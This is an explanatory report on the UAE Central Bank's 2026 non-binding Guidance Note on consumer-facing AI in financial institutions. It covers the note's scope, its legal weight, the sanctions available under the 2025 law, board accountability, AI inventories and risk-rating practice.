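# The UAE Central Bank's 2026 guidance on the use of AI by financial institutions

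## What did the UAE Central Bank issue, and whom does it cover?

The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) licenses and supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms in the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026 it issued a Guidance Note on how those firms should use artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning where the technology affects consumers. The Guidance Note is dated 11 February. The CBUAE announced it on 23 February and published the text in its online Rulebook. The Guidance Note is not legally binding, and nearly all its provisions describe what firms "should" do, but supervisors are likely to measure firms against it.

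In its announcement, CBUAE (2026) listed the guidance's principles: governance and accountability, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and data management and privacy. The governor, Khaled Mohamed Balama, presented the Guidance Note as a framework for responsible use that would strengthen consumer protection. Firms got no transitional period, according to Axxion's *The CBUAE AI Guidance Note* (2026). Axxion, a Dubai company that manages motor claims for insurers, sells AI-enabled claims handling and so has a commercial interest in insurers taking the Guidance Note seriously, but its paper quotes the text at several important points.

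### The CBUAE and the firms it licenses

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (6) of 2025* (2025) sets out the CBUAE's mandate and makes it a federal public institution that reports directly to the country's president. Its three objectives are a stable currency, a stable financial system and prudent management of the foreign reserves. Protecting consumers is among its functions rather than one of its objectives. Article 5 empowers the CBUAE to issue regulations, standards, circulars and guidelines so that firms do business competently and without harming customers' interests.

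The Guidance Note addresses all licensed financial institutions (LFIs), meaning firms that hold a CBUAE licence, and mentions insurance providers by name. The 2025 law divides LFIs into banks, which take deposits; insurers and reinsurers; and "other financial institutions", which are all other firms licensed for at least one regulated activity, including finance companies, exchange houses and payment service providers. Islamic and conventional institutions both count as LFIs, as do the local branches and subsidiaries of foreign groups.

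The number of firms covered has been growing. The 2025 law took effect on 16 September 2025, five months before the Guidance Note, and replaced separate statutes on banking and insurance. White & Case's *UAE enacts the New CBUAE Law* lists the activities that now expressly require a licence: open finance (services built on customers' sharing their financial data), payment services that use virtual assets, and insurance-related professions. Newly covered firms had until September 2026 to comply.

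The 2025 law counts brokers, loss adjusters and health insurance administrators among the insurance-related professions. If those professions are licensed financial activities, as White & Case read the law, then a broker or health administrator with a CBUAE licence appears to be an LFI, so the Guidance Note would apply to it directly. Axxion reads the Note as applying to third-party administrators, which process claims for insurers, only indirectly, through what it expects of the insurers that hire them. That may still be true of motor administrators like Axxion, which the law does not list, although the CBUAE can add professions.

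### What the Guidance Note contains

The guidance has ten sections. Al Tamimi's *AI in Insurance* (2026), a law firm's briefing for insurers, describes the approach as principles-based rather than prescriptive, and most sections do state an aim and leave the method to the financial institution.

| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions |
| 2 | Governance, and the accountability of boards and senior managers |
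| 3 | Fairness: avoiding discriminatory or manipulative outcomes |
| 4 | Transparency towards customers, and explanation of AI decisions |
| 5 | Data quality, privacy and security |
| 6 | Monitoring of AI systems, and the ability to stop them |
| 7 | Human oversight |
| 8 | Integration with a firm's existing frameworks |
| 9 | Outsourcing and outside suppliers |
| 10 | Sandboxes, collaboration and published case studies |

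The guidance focuses on AI that may affect consumers. This clearly includes chatbots that answer customers' questions and models that score loan applications. A tool that sorts a bank's internal invoices is a borderline case at most. Axxion places purely back-office AI outside the main focus but thinks the governance provisions still apply to it. That is plausible, since the AI inventory, a firm's register of its AI systems, is meant to list every system developed or deployed. The line is also hard to draw in practice. For example, a fraud filter runs in the back office but affects customers when it blocks a payment.

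Section 1 defines AI, generative AI, machine learning and "high-impact decision". UAE firms already knew the technical terms. The CBUAE's 2021 guidelines described AI as computer systems that can do tasks that traditionally require human intelligence, and machine learning as the branch of AI in which a model learns to solve a problem from experience, with little or no human intervention. Dubai's free-zone regulator uses "generative AI" to mean deep-learning models that produce content such as text, images or code. These definitions cover much more than chatbots. Under the 2021 wording, a credit-scoring model trained on past repayments would count as machine learning, even if the bank had been using it for a decade.

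"High-impact decision" is the most important term for customers, because the expectations on disclosure and opt-outs are strongest for these decisions. In the wording that Axxion quotes, an LFI makes one when it uses AI to decide a matter and the result "materially affects a customer's access" to a financial product or service. The CBUAE's two examples are decisions on a loan application and an insurance claim.

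The definition covers decisions made "using AI", a phrase that doesn't require the AI to decide alone, so a loan officer who refuses an applicant after consulting an AI score has probably made a high-impact decision. "Access" to a product must include receiving its benefits as well as obtaining it, because the second example involves insurance claims, and people who file claims already have the insurance. The definition also sets no threshold for "materially". A refused mortgage is clearly material, but a slightly higher premium, or a claim that takes a week longer because a model flagged it, could be argued either way.

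Axxion takes a broad view and would include the first sorting of claims, total-loss declarations, the size of settlements and any fraud score that affects a payout. That seems right for settlements and payouts, but for sorting claims it depends on what the sorting does. If it only decides which employee opens the file, it hardly changes the customer's access to anything.

### The financial free zones

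The UAE has two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM). The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA) regulates financial firms in the DIFC, and the Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA) regulates those in the ADGM. Many international banks, asset managers and insurers in the country operate from one of these zones.

The Guidance Note does not apply to a firm whose only licence comes from the DFSA or the FSRA, because such a firm is not an LFI. Article 2 of the 2025 law excludes both the zones themselves and the financial institutions that the zones' authorities regulate. CMS's *The new UAE Central Bank law* notes that the previous law, from 2018, also contained this exclusion. The Guidance Note itself does not mention the zones and addresses LFIs "in the United Arab Emirates", which geographically includes the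 DIFC and the ADGM. The zones' regulators have their own AI rules and expectations.

The scope is harder to apply to corporate groups that operate both on the mainland and in a free zone. The law's definition of an LFI expressly includes the mainland branch or subsidiary of an institution incorporated in a free zone. A group based in the DIFC with a CBUAE-licensed subsidiary in mainland Dubai therefore has one company inside the Guidance Note's scope and one outside it, and the two may well share an AI model. The position of a mainland bank with a DIFC branch is less clear, because the bank is an LFI but the DFSA regulates its branch. Both kinds of group will probably find it simpler to apply the stricter standard to a shared model than to maintain two versions.

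A free-zone firm that sells to consumers on the mainland may need a CBUAE licence to do so. Gibson Dunn's *UAE Central Bank Issues New Central Bank Law Consolidating Financial Sector Regulation* warns that the federal ban on unlicensed financial activity can catch any firm that targets UAE retail customers, even one with a free-zone licence. The law firm relies on the 2004 statute on the zones, which exempts them from federal civil and commercial law but not from other federal law. This reading is consistent with the flat exclusion in Article 2 only if the exclusion covers what a firm does within its zone and not what it sells outside. The Guidance Note would not govern such a firm's chatbot while the firm had no CBUAE licence, but it would apply if the firm had to obtain one to offer the service.

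### What came before

The CBUAE's earlier text on the subject, the 2021 *Guidelines for Financial Institutions adopting Enabling Technologies*, did cover the zones. The CBUAE issued it jointly with the DFSA, the FSRA and the Securities and Commodities Authority, the federal markets regulator. It applied to firms licensed by any of the four, so a bank in Abu Dhabi and a fund manager in the DIFC could work from the same document.

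Those guidelines covered six technologies: AI, application programming interfaces (the connections through which programs exchange data), cloud computing, biometrics, big data analytics and distributed ledgers. Under principles that applied to all six, firms should have audit, compliance and risk staff who understand the technology, arrange periodic independent reviews and train the people who handle the technology. The regulators expected each firm to apply the guidelines in proportion to its size and the risk of its activities. Any binding rule that conflicted with the guidelines took precedence.

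Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes the Guidance Note as building on the 2021 text, and the two do cover some of the same topics. In 2021, however, the regulators wrote mainly about managing the risks of new technology to institutions and the financial system. The CBUAE wrote the 2026 note alone and focused on the customers affected by institutions' decisions.

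The Guidance Note follows several years of national AI policy. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and announced an AI university in 2019, according to The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI*. The government's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 sets the overall direction, and the CBUAE describes the Guidance Note as aligned with it. The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of AI, issued in July 2024, sets out general principles for all sectors, and Axxion lists it among the instruments the Guidance Note cross-refers to. Hadef & Partners (2026), a UAE law firm, sees the Guidance Note as the point at which such policy became concrete expectations from a financial supervisor.

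### How much AI the firms use

The most detailed recent figures on AI use come from the DIFC, a financial free zone that the guidance does not cover. DFSA (2025), in its *Artificial Intelligence Survey 2025*, reported answers from 661 firms there, 88% of those it asked. The share using AI rose from 33% (177 firms) in 2024 to 52% (345 firms) in June 2025. The number using generative AI rose from 119 to 317, an increase of 166%.

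Pinsent Masons cites that last figure as evidence of a surge in AI use in the UAE's financial sector, while noting that the DIFC is a separate jurisdiction. None of the firms answered as a CBUAE licensee, so the figure is only indirect evidence about the institutions the Guidance Note addresses. The raw counts also overstate the growth, because more firms took part in 2025 than in 2024, when 544 replied. As a share of respondents, generative AI use more than doubled in a year, from about 22% to about 48%.

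Most of this use was shallow, and little of it involved customers. Only 29 firms called AI critical to any area of their business, up from 17, while 263 reported proofs of concept. About 79% of the uses were internal, in areas such as legal work, finance, compliance and audit. If CBUAE-licensed firms were similar to those in the DIFC, consumer-facing AI, the subject of the Guidance Note, was the smaller part of their AI use in mid-2025. But they may differ, since retail banks and motor insurers deal with the public far more than a typical DIFC firm does.

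AI use may also have changed since the same survey, in which 60% of firms expected to use more AI within twelve months. By November 2026, *How AI Is Transforming Dubai's Banking Sector* (Hancock, 2026) described AI as a strategic priority for the city's banks as they moved towards more advanced systems.

### Encouragement as well as caution

The CBUAE's Guidance Note encourages firms to use AI as well as setting safeguards, though press coverage has focused on the safeguards. Section 5(e) encourages firms to use AI to detect fraud and financial crime, but it is easy to miss because it appears among the provisions on data and security. Fraud detection involves both aims. A fraud model protects customers as a group, but if it wrongly flags an honest claim, it may contribute to the kind of high-impact decision about which the CBUAE is most cautious.

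Section 10 encourages firms to take part in the UAE's AI sandboxes and its Innovation Hub, to collaborate, and to publish case studies. A sandbox lets a firm test a new product under a regulator's supervision before offering it widely. The CBUAE already had a general sandbox, for which CBUAE (2024) issued conditions in June 2024 to attract start-ups and international fintech companies. HSBC and Al Maryah Community Bank have begun working on AI with an innovation hub at the Emirates Institute of Finance (EIF), where HSBC intends to pilot tools for everyday banking.

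Case studies may be the most useful item on the list. When the DFSA asked firms in the DIFC what they wanted from their regulator, 459 of the 661 requested papers on AI use cases, governance and similar topics, and 526 wanted to know how existing rules applied to AI. A principles-based text leaves much of that unanswered, and worked examples from firms that already use AI systems with customers would help.

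## Is the guidance binding, and what can happen to a firm that ignores it?

Ignoring the Guidance Note does not in itself break the law, and the law firms Hadef & Partners (2026) and Pinsent Masons both describe the note as non-binding. But the same conduct may breach a binding rule, and the CBUAE's examiners may judge the firm against the note. The wording of the 2025 law also supports an argument, apparently untested, that the CBUAE could punish a firm directly for departing from its guidance.

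### How strongly the provisions are worded

Most provisions use one of four verb forms, which the table ranks from strongest to weakest. The last column is an inference from the wording, not something the CBUAE has published.

| Wording | Example | What an examiner could reasonably ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| "are expected to" | Establish a documented AI governance framework in proportion to the firm's size, nature and complexity | The framework |
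| "should" | Stress-test AI systems periodically for bias and unintended consequences | The test results, or a good reason for having none |
| "should consider" | Offer customers an opt-out from AI decisions | Evidence that the firm weighed the option |
| "are encouraged to" | Take part in the UAE's AI sandboxes | Nothing |

The two strongest forms, "are expected to" and "should", differ little in practice. The first indicates what the supervisor will look for and the second recommends a course of action, but neither creates a legal duty. "Should consider" is noticeably weaker. A bank meets such a provision if it weighs an opt-out, concludes that it cannot run its lending without the model and records its reasons. Al Tamimi lists customer risk, fairness and operational feasibility among the factors to weigh, so a firm may take its own costs into account.

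Under its closing paragraph, the Guidance Note supplements existing law rather than replacing it. Following the guidance is therefore no defence to a breach of a binding rule. An insurer could run every recommended bias test and still breach the Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards, the CBUAE's binding rules on the treatment of consumers, by treating a claimant unfairly. The insurer also could not excuse the breach on the ground that the guidance only says "should".

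### "Rules", "bans" and "rights" in the press

News reports often used stronger language. *UAE Central Bank issues new rules on AI use* (Dayanand) has "rules" in its headline and "guidance" in its opening sentence. The National kept to "guidelines". *Experts welcome CBUAE's guidelines on use of AI by financial institutions* (Reddy, 2026), in Abu Dhabi's Aletihad newspaper, states that institutions "must" keep documentation on their models and "must" ensure that their systems do not discriminate. It also describes the note as "mandating" compliance with applicable data laws, which is correct in substance, but only because those laws bind firms anyway.

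The Guidance Note cannot prohibit anything by itself, although Gulf News' *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank* says AI "cannot be used for manipulative sales practices". But a salesperson who manipulated customers would probably breach the binding duty to treat them honestly and fairly, and a bank is not exempt from that duty when it uses a chatbot instead. The article may therefore be roughly right about what banks can do, while naming the wrong source for the prohibition.

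"Right" is the most misleading of the three words. Pinsent Masons writes that consumers are "within their rights" to request human review of an AI decision. Anyone may make that request, but a legal right would oblige the firm to grant it, and a non-binding document cannot create that obligation. The CBUAE added to the confusion in its announcement, where the governor referred to "data protection requirements" in the same sentence as principles.

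### How non-binding guidance can still matter

Binding rules already apply to much of what the guidance covers. Frederik Bisbjerg, an insurance consultant, argues that what is new is the "consolidation", because most of the guidance's substance comes from instruments already in force. The table matches the guidance's main subjects to three of these instruments: the Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards; the Model Management Standards (MMS), the CBUAE's 2022 rules on how banks build, check and monitor their models; and the 2025 law.

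| Subject in the Guidance Note | Binding instrument | What that instrument requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fair outcomes | Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards | Honest and fair treatment, in consumers' best interests |
| Testing and monitoring of models | MMS (banks only) | Proper building, checking and monitoring of models |
| Disclosure to customers | Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards; 2025 law, Article 149(7) | Clear, accessible information on fees, terms and risks |
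| Explanation of decisions | 2025 law, Article 148(3) (banks and insurers) | Written reasons for rejecting a complaint or claim |
| Customer data | 2025 law, Article 147 | Confidentiality, with limited exceptions |
| Fraud detection | 2025 law, Article 149(1) | Robust mechanisms to prevent and detect fraud |

Other binding rules apply to particular uses of AI. Bisbjerg also lists the federal data protection law and the CBUAE's outsourcing regulation for banks. The Telemarketing Regulation may cover sales calls made with AI.

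If a lender's model refuses applicants of one nationality far more often than others with similar finances, the lender should, under the Guidance Note, have looked for this and corrected it. If the CBUAE took action, it would probably cite the duty of fairness in the Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards. The guidance would help the CBUAE show what a careful lender would have done, and the lender would struggle to claim that it had not been warned.

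The overlap is only partial. The customer-protection chapter of the 2025 law, Articles 147 to 152, does not mention AI and gives customers no way to opt out of it. Bisbjerg's point about consolidation applies better to banks than to the insurers he advises, because the MMS do not bind insurers and the outsourcing regulation he lists was written for banks. An insurer that has never kept formal model records therefore faces more new expectations than a bank does.

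The guidance is more likely to affect firms day to day through supervision. Hadef & Partners expects it to form part of "supervisory dialogue and regulatory assessments", and thinks regulators will examine AI within their existing reviews of conduct, credit and operational risk. Bisbjerg warns that insurers will have to show in any examination that they oversee their suppliers. An examiner who finds no record of a bank's AI systems can question the bank's risk management without proving that any customer was harmed.

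The CBUAE has given firms a deadline to comply with other guidance. In its guidance on money laundering, it expected LFIs to "demonstrate compliance with its requirements within one month". The comparison is imperfect because that document explains how firms can meet duties already in statute.

A firm can also make parts of the guidance binding on itself through its contracts. Pinsent Masons suggests that firms consider whether to state in their terms and conditions that customers can request human review or challenge a decision. Article 148(3) of the 2025 law requires banks and insurers to handle complaints and claims in accordance with their contractual terms. A bank that promises human review in its loan agreement therefore turns a recommendation into an obligation that the customer can enforce.

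### Could the CBUAE punish a departure from guidance directly?

The argument that the CBUAE could sanction a firm for ignoring the guidance rests on the word "guidelines" in Article 168, the main article on sanctions in the UAE's 2025 law. Under that article, the CBUAE may impose sanctions when a firm violates the law itself or the "regulations, decisions, rules, standards, guidelines or instructions" issued to implement it. The CBUAE's *Legislation* page, which answers common questions about the law, repeats the list with "guidelines" included.

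The word appears to be new. Article 137 of the previous law, in the UAE Ministry of Justice's *Federal Decree Law No. 14*, had a nearly identical list without it. But both texts are English translations, and the Arabic versions might not differ on this point. Arabic is the official language of UAE legislation.

There are good reasons to doubt that the word "Guidelines" makes the Guidance Note enforceable. A sanction under Article 168 requires a violation, and it is hard for a firm to violate a recommendation, and harder still to violate a request to consider an option. The word may also refer only to texts that impose requirements, whatever their title. Hadef & Partners and Pinsent Masons both knew of the 2025 law when they called the guidance non-binding.

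A direct sanction therefore looks unlikely for most provisions. The CBUAE would have its best case against a firm that completely ignored the strongest wording, for instance by using AI to decide loans with no governance framework. Even then, it would be safer for the CBUAE to cite a binding regulation. The CBUAE could have issued binding rules instead of guidance. In the same month as the Guidance Note, it issued a regulation on licensing insurance companies, according to Hadef & Partners' *UAE Central Bank Law 2026 developments and the September 2026 reconciliation deadline* (2026).

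### The sanctions in the 2025 law

Once the CBUAE establishes a violation, Article 168 gives it wide discretion. It may combine several measures, of which these are the most relevant to a firm's use of AI:

| Provision | Sanction or measure | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 168(1)(a)–(b) | Caution; order to correct the violation | LFIs (a caution can go to any violator) |
| Art. 168(1)(c), (p) | Restrictions on activities or on the licence | LFIs |
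| Art. 168(1)(f)–(g) | Ban on new insurance contracts; cap on premiums | Insurers and reinsurers |
| Art. 168(1)(k) | Return of money obtained from customers through the violation | Any violator |
| Art. 168(1)(l) | Fine of up to ten times the funds involved or the unjust gain | Any violator |
| Art. 168(1)(m) | Fine of up to AED 1 billion (about US$272 million) | LFIs |
| Art. 168(1)(o) | Loss of licence | LFIs |
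| Art. 168(1)(q)–(r) | Fine of AED 100,000 to AED 5 million; ban from functions at LFIs | Authorised individuals |

"Authorised individuals" are people whom the CBUAE has approved for influential positions at a firm. The CBUAE can also remove them from their posts under Article 168(1)(e).

If a firm's AI system overcharged thousands of customers, an order to return the money could cost the firm more than a modest fine. An order restricting activities could be worse for a lender that depends on automated decisions, because the lender might have to stop offering a product until it had fixed the model.

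The governor imposes these sanctions, except for the loss of a licence, which the board of directors decides. The CBUAE must notify the firm of the decision, with reasons, within 15 working days. The firm then has 20 working days to challenge it before the Grievances and Appeals Committee, an independent body that includes at least one judge. A challenge does not automatically suspend the sanction, and the committee may fine an unsuccessful applicant up to AED 100,000. The Federal Supreme Court hears any further appeal. The committee cannot hear challenges to general regulatory instruments, so a firm could probably contest a fine based on the Guidance Note but not the note itself.

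Ignoring guidance is not one of the criminal offences in Articles 170 to 180, but a firm could commit some of those offences while dealing with the CBUAE about its AI. Under Article 179, giving the CBUAE misleading or incomplete information, or concealing facts from its examiners, can lead to imprisonment, a fine of at least AED 500,000, or both. A bank that left a troublesome credit model out of the records it gave to examiners would risk far more than one that admitted having no AI inventory. The manager in charge faces the same penalties under Article 181 if they knew of the violation or caused it through negligence.

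### Three figures that need correcting

The maximum fine for insurers is now AED 1 billion, the same as for banks. Some commentary on the Guidance Note cites a maximum of AED 100 million under the 2023 insurance law, but Article 185 of the 2025 law had already repealed that law when the CBUAE issued the guidance. The AED 100 million figure does appear in other provisions of the 2025 law, including Article 175, on the offence of violating the conditions or restrictions of a licence.

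The law sets no minimum for the general fine on an LFI, and its AED 100,000 minimum applies to authorised individuals. The CBUAE's summary on its *Legislation* page seems to merge the two rules, giving a range of AED 100,000 to AED 1 billion for financial penalties. The page includes a warning that the law prevails over its answers, and Pinsent Masons' *CBUAE updates guidance for technology firms after regulation shift* (2026) describes those answers as not legally binding.

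Sources disagree about the old maximum fine as well. White & Case puts it at AED 200 million, while the Ministry of Justice's translation of the 2018 law, as amended in 2021, gives AED 2 million for firms. The translation is probably wrong, since it gives the same maximum for individuals. The discrepancy affects how much the maximum rose, but not what a firm risks today.

### Old rules and the one-year adjustment period

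The 2025 law replaced the earlier statutes, but Article 183 keeps the regulations, standards, guidelines and circulars made under those statutes in force until the CBUAE replaces them. The Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards and the MMS therefore still bind the firms they cover, and the 2021 guidelines on enabling technologies still apply as guidelines.

Article 184 gave everyone subject to the law one year to adjust to its provisions, ending on 16 September 2026, and allowed the CBUAE's board to extend the period. The board does not appear to have done so. *Deadline for providers of "digital financial activities" ends on 16 September* (Al Menshawi, 2026), an Arabic article in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, still gave that date eight days beforehand, and no later announcement of an extension was found.

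The one-year grace period in Article 184 applies only to the provisions of the law, not to the Guidance Note. The CBUAE could still impose fines during that year, as a case from July 2026 shows.

### How lawyers and industry read it

Advisers mostly agree on what firms should do but differ on how much legal weight to give the guidance. Hadef & Partners says most explicitly that the pressure on firms will come through supervision, and considers fully automated credit or insurance decisions with no possibility of human intervention "unlikely to meet supervisory expectations". Pinsent Masons calls the principles non-binding, but one of its lawyers, Martin Hayward, also speaks of the CBUAE "requiring" proportionate governance and ongoing testing.

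Al Tamimi goes furthest in treating the guidance as binding. It writes of "explicit consumer protection obligations" and describes biased outcomes as failures of regulatory compliance. That is correct where the bias breaches a binding duty of fairness, but the guidance alone cannot create such a duty. Al Tamimi also describes the note and the 2021 guidelines as a two-tier regulatory system, with the older text setting "baseline requirements". Both tiers are guidance, so the binding rules are found elsewhere.

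The industry figures Reddy quoted in the days after the announcement reacted favourably. Mustafa Domanic of the consultancy Oliver Wyman thought that greater certainty would speed up banks' adoption of AI. But he also said that banks cannot easily apply traditional validation methods to large language models from outside suppliers, and that data from abroad might not represent the UAE's diverse and changing population. Benjamin Ward of the insurance broker Marsh said firms would need evidence of responsible practice, and warned that standard cyber and professional indemnity policies might not cover AI errors.

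These comments are little evidence of how banks and insurers received the guidance. Reddy's third expert came from the consultancy Mercer, and all three companies belong to the same professional-services group. They sell advice or insurance that firms may buy in response to the guidance, and none has to run a bank's lending models under the CBUAE's supervision.

### Enforcement so far

No CBUAE sanction, published examination finding or circular specifically about AI has come to light between the note's release in February 2026 and early December. The note does not appear to have been amended in that time either, though Al Tamimi describes it as a "living framework" that the CBUAE will adapt as the use of AI develops.

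The lack of published cases is weak evidence that firms are meeting the expectations. Article 168(7) allows the CBUAE to publish its decisions but does not require it to, and a supervisor can privately press a bank to change a model. Ten months is also a short time to examine a firm, establish a violation and impose a sanction.

The CBUAE has, however, used the 2025 law to enforce the binding consumer rules. On 6 July 2026, it announced a fine of AED 1.82 million on the UAE branch of a foreign bank (CBUAE, 2026). CBUAE examiners had found that the branch failed to issue a liability letter, which states what a customer owes, within the required seven days. The CBUAE treated this as a breach of its consumer protection regulations and standards. The case did not involve AI, and the fine was less than 0.2% of the maximum, but examiners could also find that a firm's use of AI breached a binding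 rule, and the CBUAE could then fine the firm. Such a breach would be harder to prove, because deciding whether a credit model is unfair takes more judgement than checking whether a deadline was missed.

New binding rules also let the CBUAE sanction more kinds of conduct. A regulation protecting small and medium-sized businesses, which took effect on 13 September 2026, sets controls and time limits for banks and finance companies, including for opening accounts (Al Menshawi, 2026, *Regulation protecting small and medium-sized business customers takes effect*). A bank that uses AI to screen applications from small businesses will have to meet those limits however its model works. The same month, Rasheed (2026), in *New UAE Central Bank rules target outages, fraud and cyberattacks*, reported a new regulation on operational risk, the risk of loss from failed systems, processes or people. A faulty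 AI system could cause such a failure, so a bank may have binding duties over its AI under this regulation, even though it was written for technology in general.

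## What is expected of boards and senior managers?

Under Section 2 of the Guidance Note, a firm's board and senior managers should be accountable for its AI systems and their results. They should have a documented framework for governing AI, regular reports on the AI systems, staff who can challenge the results, and an inventory of every system. Banks already have similar binding duties under the MMS.

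### A framework in proportion to the firm

The governance framework should be "commensurate with the size, nature and complexity" of the firm's operations, in the wording Axxion quotes. An exchange house whose only AI is a purchased fraud filter could probably manage with a few pages naming the people who approved the filter, monitor it and can switch it off. A large bank that uses models in lending, collections and customer service would need committees, approval stages and written policies.

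Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026* (2026) describes the framework as proportionate to a firm's "AI usage", which differs slightly from the Guidance Note's wording. An online lender with 30 employees may let a model make nearly all its loan decisions, and so rely on AI more than many large banks do. The word "nature" in the Guidance Note probably gives a supervisor enough reason to expect more from such a lender than its size suggests.

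### Accountability and personal liability

Boards and senior managers are accountable for the outcomes of AI systems as well as the systems themselves, so it is not enough for a board to approve an AI policy once. If a claims model underpaid customers for a year, the board should be able to explain to the CBUAE how it oversaw the model, not just reply that the data team or a supplier had built it. Hadef & Partners lists among boards' and senior managers' responsibilities staffing, in-house skills and whether AI use fits the firm's risk appetite, meaning the amount of risk the board is willing to accept.

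Under the Guidance Note, the board is accountable to the supervisor for how the firm uses AI. The note is non-binding, so it cannot itself create personal legal liability, which would allow a regulator to penalise directors or someone else to claim money from them. The privacy consultancy Tsaaro writes that the board is "now directly liable for AI performance", but the same article calls the Guidance Note non-binding.

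Authorised individuals can face the 2025 law's personal sanctions only for a violation, and a model's poor performance is not in itself a violation. According to Chambers and Partners' *New CBUAE Law No. 6 of 2025*, the CBUAE can also remove board members under Article 142 when a firm breaches or is likely to breach its capital or liquidity requirements, or deteriorates significantly. This power depends on the firm's finances, regardless of what caused the damage, so large enough losses from a faulty credit model could trigger it.

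### Reports, and people who can challenge the results

Senior managers and the board should receive regular reports on the performance and risks of the firm's AI, though the guidance does not say how often. Hadef & Partners suggests that the reports cover performance, bias tests, complaints, incidents and model drift, which is the loss of accuracy as customers or the economy change. Directors would learn more from the number of customers who complained about AI decisions, and how many of those decisions the firm reversed, than from an average accuracy figure alone.

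The control functions, including risk, compliance, internal audit and IT, should understand AI well enough to challenge its outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, explains that people need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change if their challenge is to be effective. Many firms will find the requirement for standing the hardest to meet. A compliance officer may notice that a new model refuses far more self-employed applicants than the old one did, but raising the problem achieves little if the sales department can launch the model anyway.

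### The AI inventory

Each entry in the AI inventory should give at least the system's name, purpose and risk rating. A board can learn from these what AI the firm uses, but managing the systems requires more detail. A firm would probably also want to record each system's owner, supplier and version, the data it uses, the date of its last test and whether it contributes to high-impact decisions.

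A firm also has to decide what counts as one system. Suppose a bank uses a single large language model, a model that generates text, to answer customers, draft internal emails and sort complaints. These uses carry very different risks, so three entries would be more informative than one. AI features inside ordinary software are another difficulty. Read literally, the provision covers the spam filter in the firm's email, but it would be sensible to give such tools only a brief entry.

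Axxion combines the inventory with a log of every high-impact decision, recording the inputs, model version, output, confidence score, time and action taken. The provision on the inventory covers only a list of systems, but keeping a log is still good advice, because without one an insurer would struggle to explain months later why its model rejected a claim.

### Models that firms "have no control over"

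The Guidance Note also states that firms should not employ AI models "they have no control over". This is easy to apply to a model that a bank built and runs itself. It is much harder to apply to an LLM that runs on a supplier's computers, where the bank sends in text and receives text back. Control over such a model could mean several things:

| Kind of control | What the firm can do | Is it possible with a supplier's LLM? |
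|---|---|---|
| Over stopping | Switch the model off and continue without it | Yes, if the firm has a fallback |
| Over use | Choose the tasks, the instructions, the data it sends and who checks the answers | Yes |
| Over change | Keep a tested version and decide when to move to a new one | Sometimes, depending on the supplier and the contract |
| Over the model itself | Inspect or alter its internal parameters | Usually not, unless the firm runs a downloadable model |

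Requiring the last kind would rule out most commercial LLMs. The CBUAE is unlikely to have meant this, because Section 9 explains how firms should manage AI from outside suppliers. The meaning clearly includes control over stopping, since under Section 6 firms should always retain the "clear and immediate ability" to cease using a model. But that requirement alone is very easy to meet, because a firm can stop using almost any online service by no longer sending it data.

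The most plausible reading is therefore that an institution should control when a model is stopped and how it is used, and also how it is changed if it affects customers. If a supplier can replace a chatbot's model overnight, a bank that has tested the chatbot's answers about fees knows little about how it will answer next month.

On this reading, some common practices would fail. If employees paste customers' files into a public chatbot through their personal accounts, the firm can neither monitor nor stop that use of AI. The same applies if a software supplier adds an AI feature to an insurer's claims system with no way to turn it off. Neither tool is likely to appear in the firm's inventory.

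### How to rate a system's risk

Under Section 8, AI risk belongs in the firm-wide risk framework, alongside risks such as credit losses and cyberattacks. This partly repeats a binding rule for banks. The Central Bank of the UAE's Risk Management Regulation already requires a bank's risk framework to give a bank-wide view of all material risks, which would include any material risk from AI.

Firms should rate each system on five factors: data, capability, controls, impact and dependence. The Guidance Note gives no scale, so the example below uses an illustrative one, from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk), to rate two systems at an imaginary bank. The example's definitions of the factors are also only one reasonable interpretation.

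| | Loan-scoring model | Internal document search tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Estimates how likely an applicant is to repay | Answers employees' questions from the bank's manuals, using an LLM |
| **Data** | 3: income, debts and repayment history | 2: confidential manuals, but no customer files |
| **Capability** | 1: produces one score from fixed inputs | 3: writes free text on any subject and can invent a policy |
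| **Controls** | 1: yearly independent checks; an officer reviews refusals | 2: shows its source passages, but nobody checks the answers routinely |
| **Impact** | 3: can cost a customer a loan | 1: mostly wastes an employee's time |
| **Dependence** | 3: staff could not process all applications by hand | 1: employees can look in the manuals themselves |
| **Average** | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Both averages round to 2, so a bank that averaged the scores would rate both systems as medium risk. That is a poor result, because only the loan model can deny someone a mortgage. Its good controls and narrow capability offset its effect on customers in the average. The bank could avoid this by never setting the overall rating below the impact score. The loan model would then rate as high and the search tool would stay at medium.

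Ratings also depend on how people use a system. If call-centre employees began using the search tool to tell customers whether their insurance covered a claim, its impact score would rise to 3 even though the software had not changed. The rating given at launch would then be misleading, so the firm should review ratings when a system's use or technology changes.

### What the MMS require of banks

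The Central Bank of the UAE's *Model Management Standards* (2022) apply to all licensed banks, including Islamic banks and the UAE branches of foreign ones. Small banks are not exempt, but they can use simple models if they design them properly. Provisions with "must" are mandatory, and those with "should" are strongly recommended. The companion *Model Management Guidance* uses only "should", but banks that depart from it should justify their choice, which the central bank will review.

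| Subject | What banks must do | What another LFI could do voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | Take each model through development, validation before launch, implementation, use and monitoring, and independent validation, then recalibrate, rebuild or retire it if necessary | Set dates for approving and reviewing each AI system |
| Grading | Sort models into at least two tiers by risk | Use the rating from the AI inventory |
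| Ownership | Give each model a sufficiently senior internal owner | Name one manager for each system |
| Validation | Have people independent of the developers check each model | Ask another team or an outside reviewer to check the riskiest systems |
| Oversight | Set up a model committee that meets at least quarterly; report to the board at least yearly | Add AI to an existing risk committee's agenda |

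A model's owner is accountable for getting the work on it done but does not have to do all of it. The risk department must own statistical risk models, such as those that predict loan defaults. Business departments must not own them, because a sales team that earns more by lending more has a reason to prefer a lenient model. For the same reason, business departments cannot hold a majority on the model committee.

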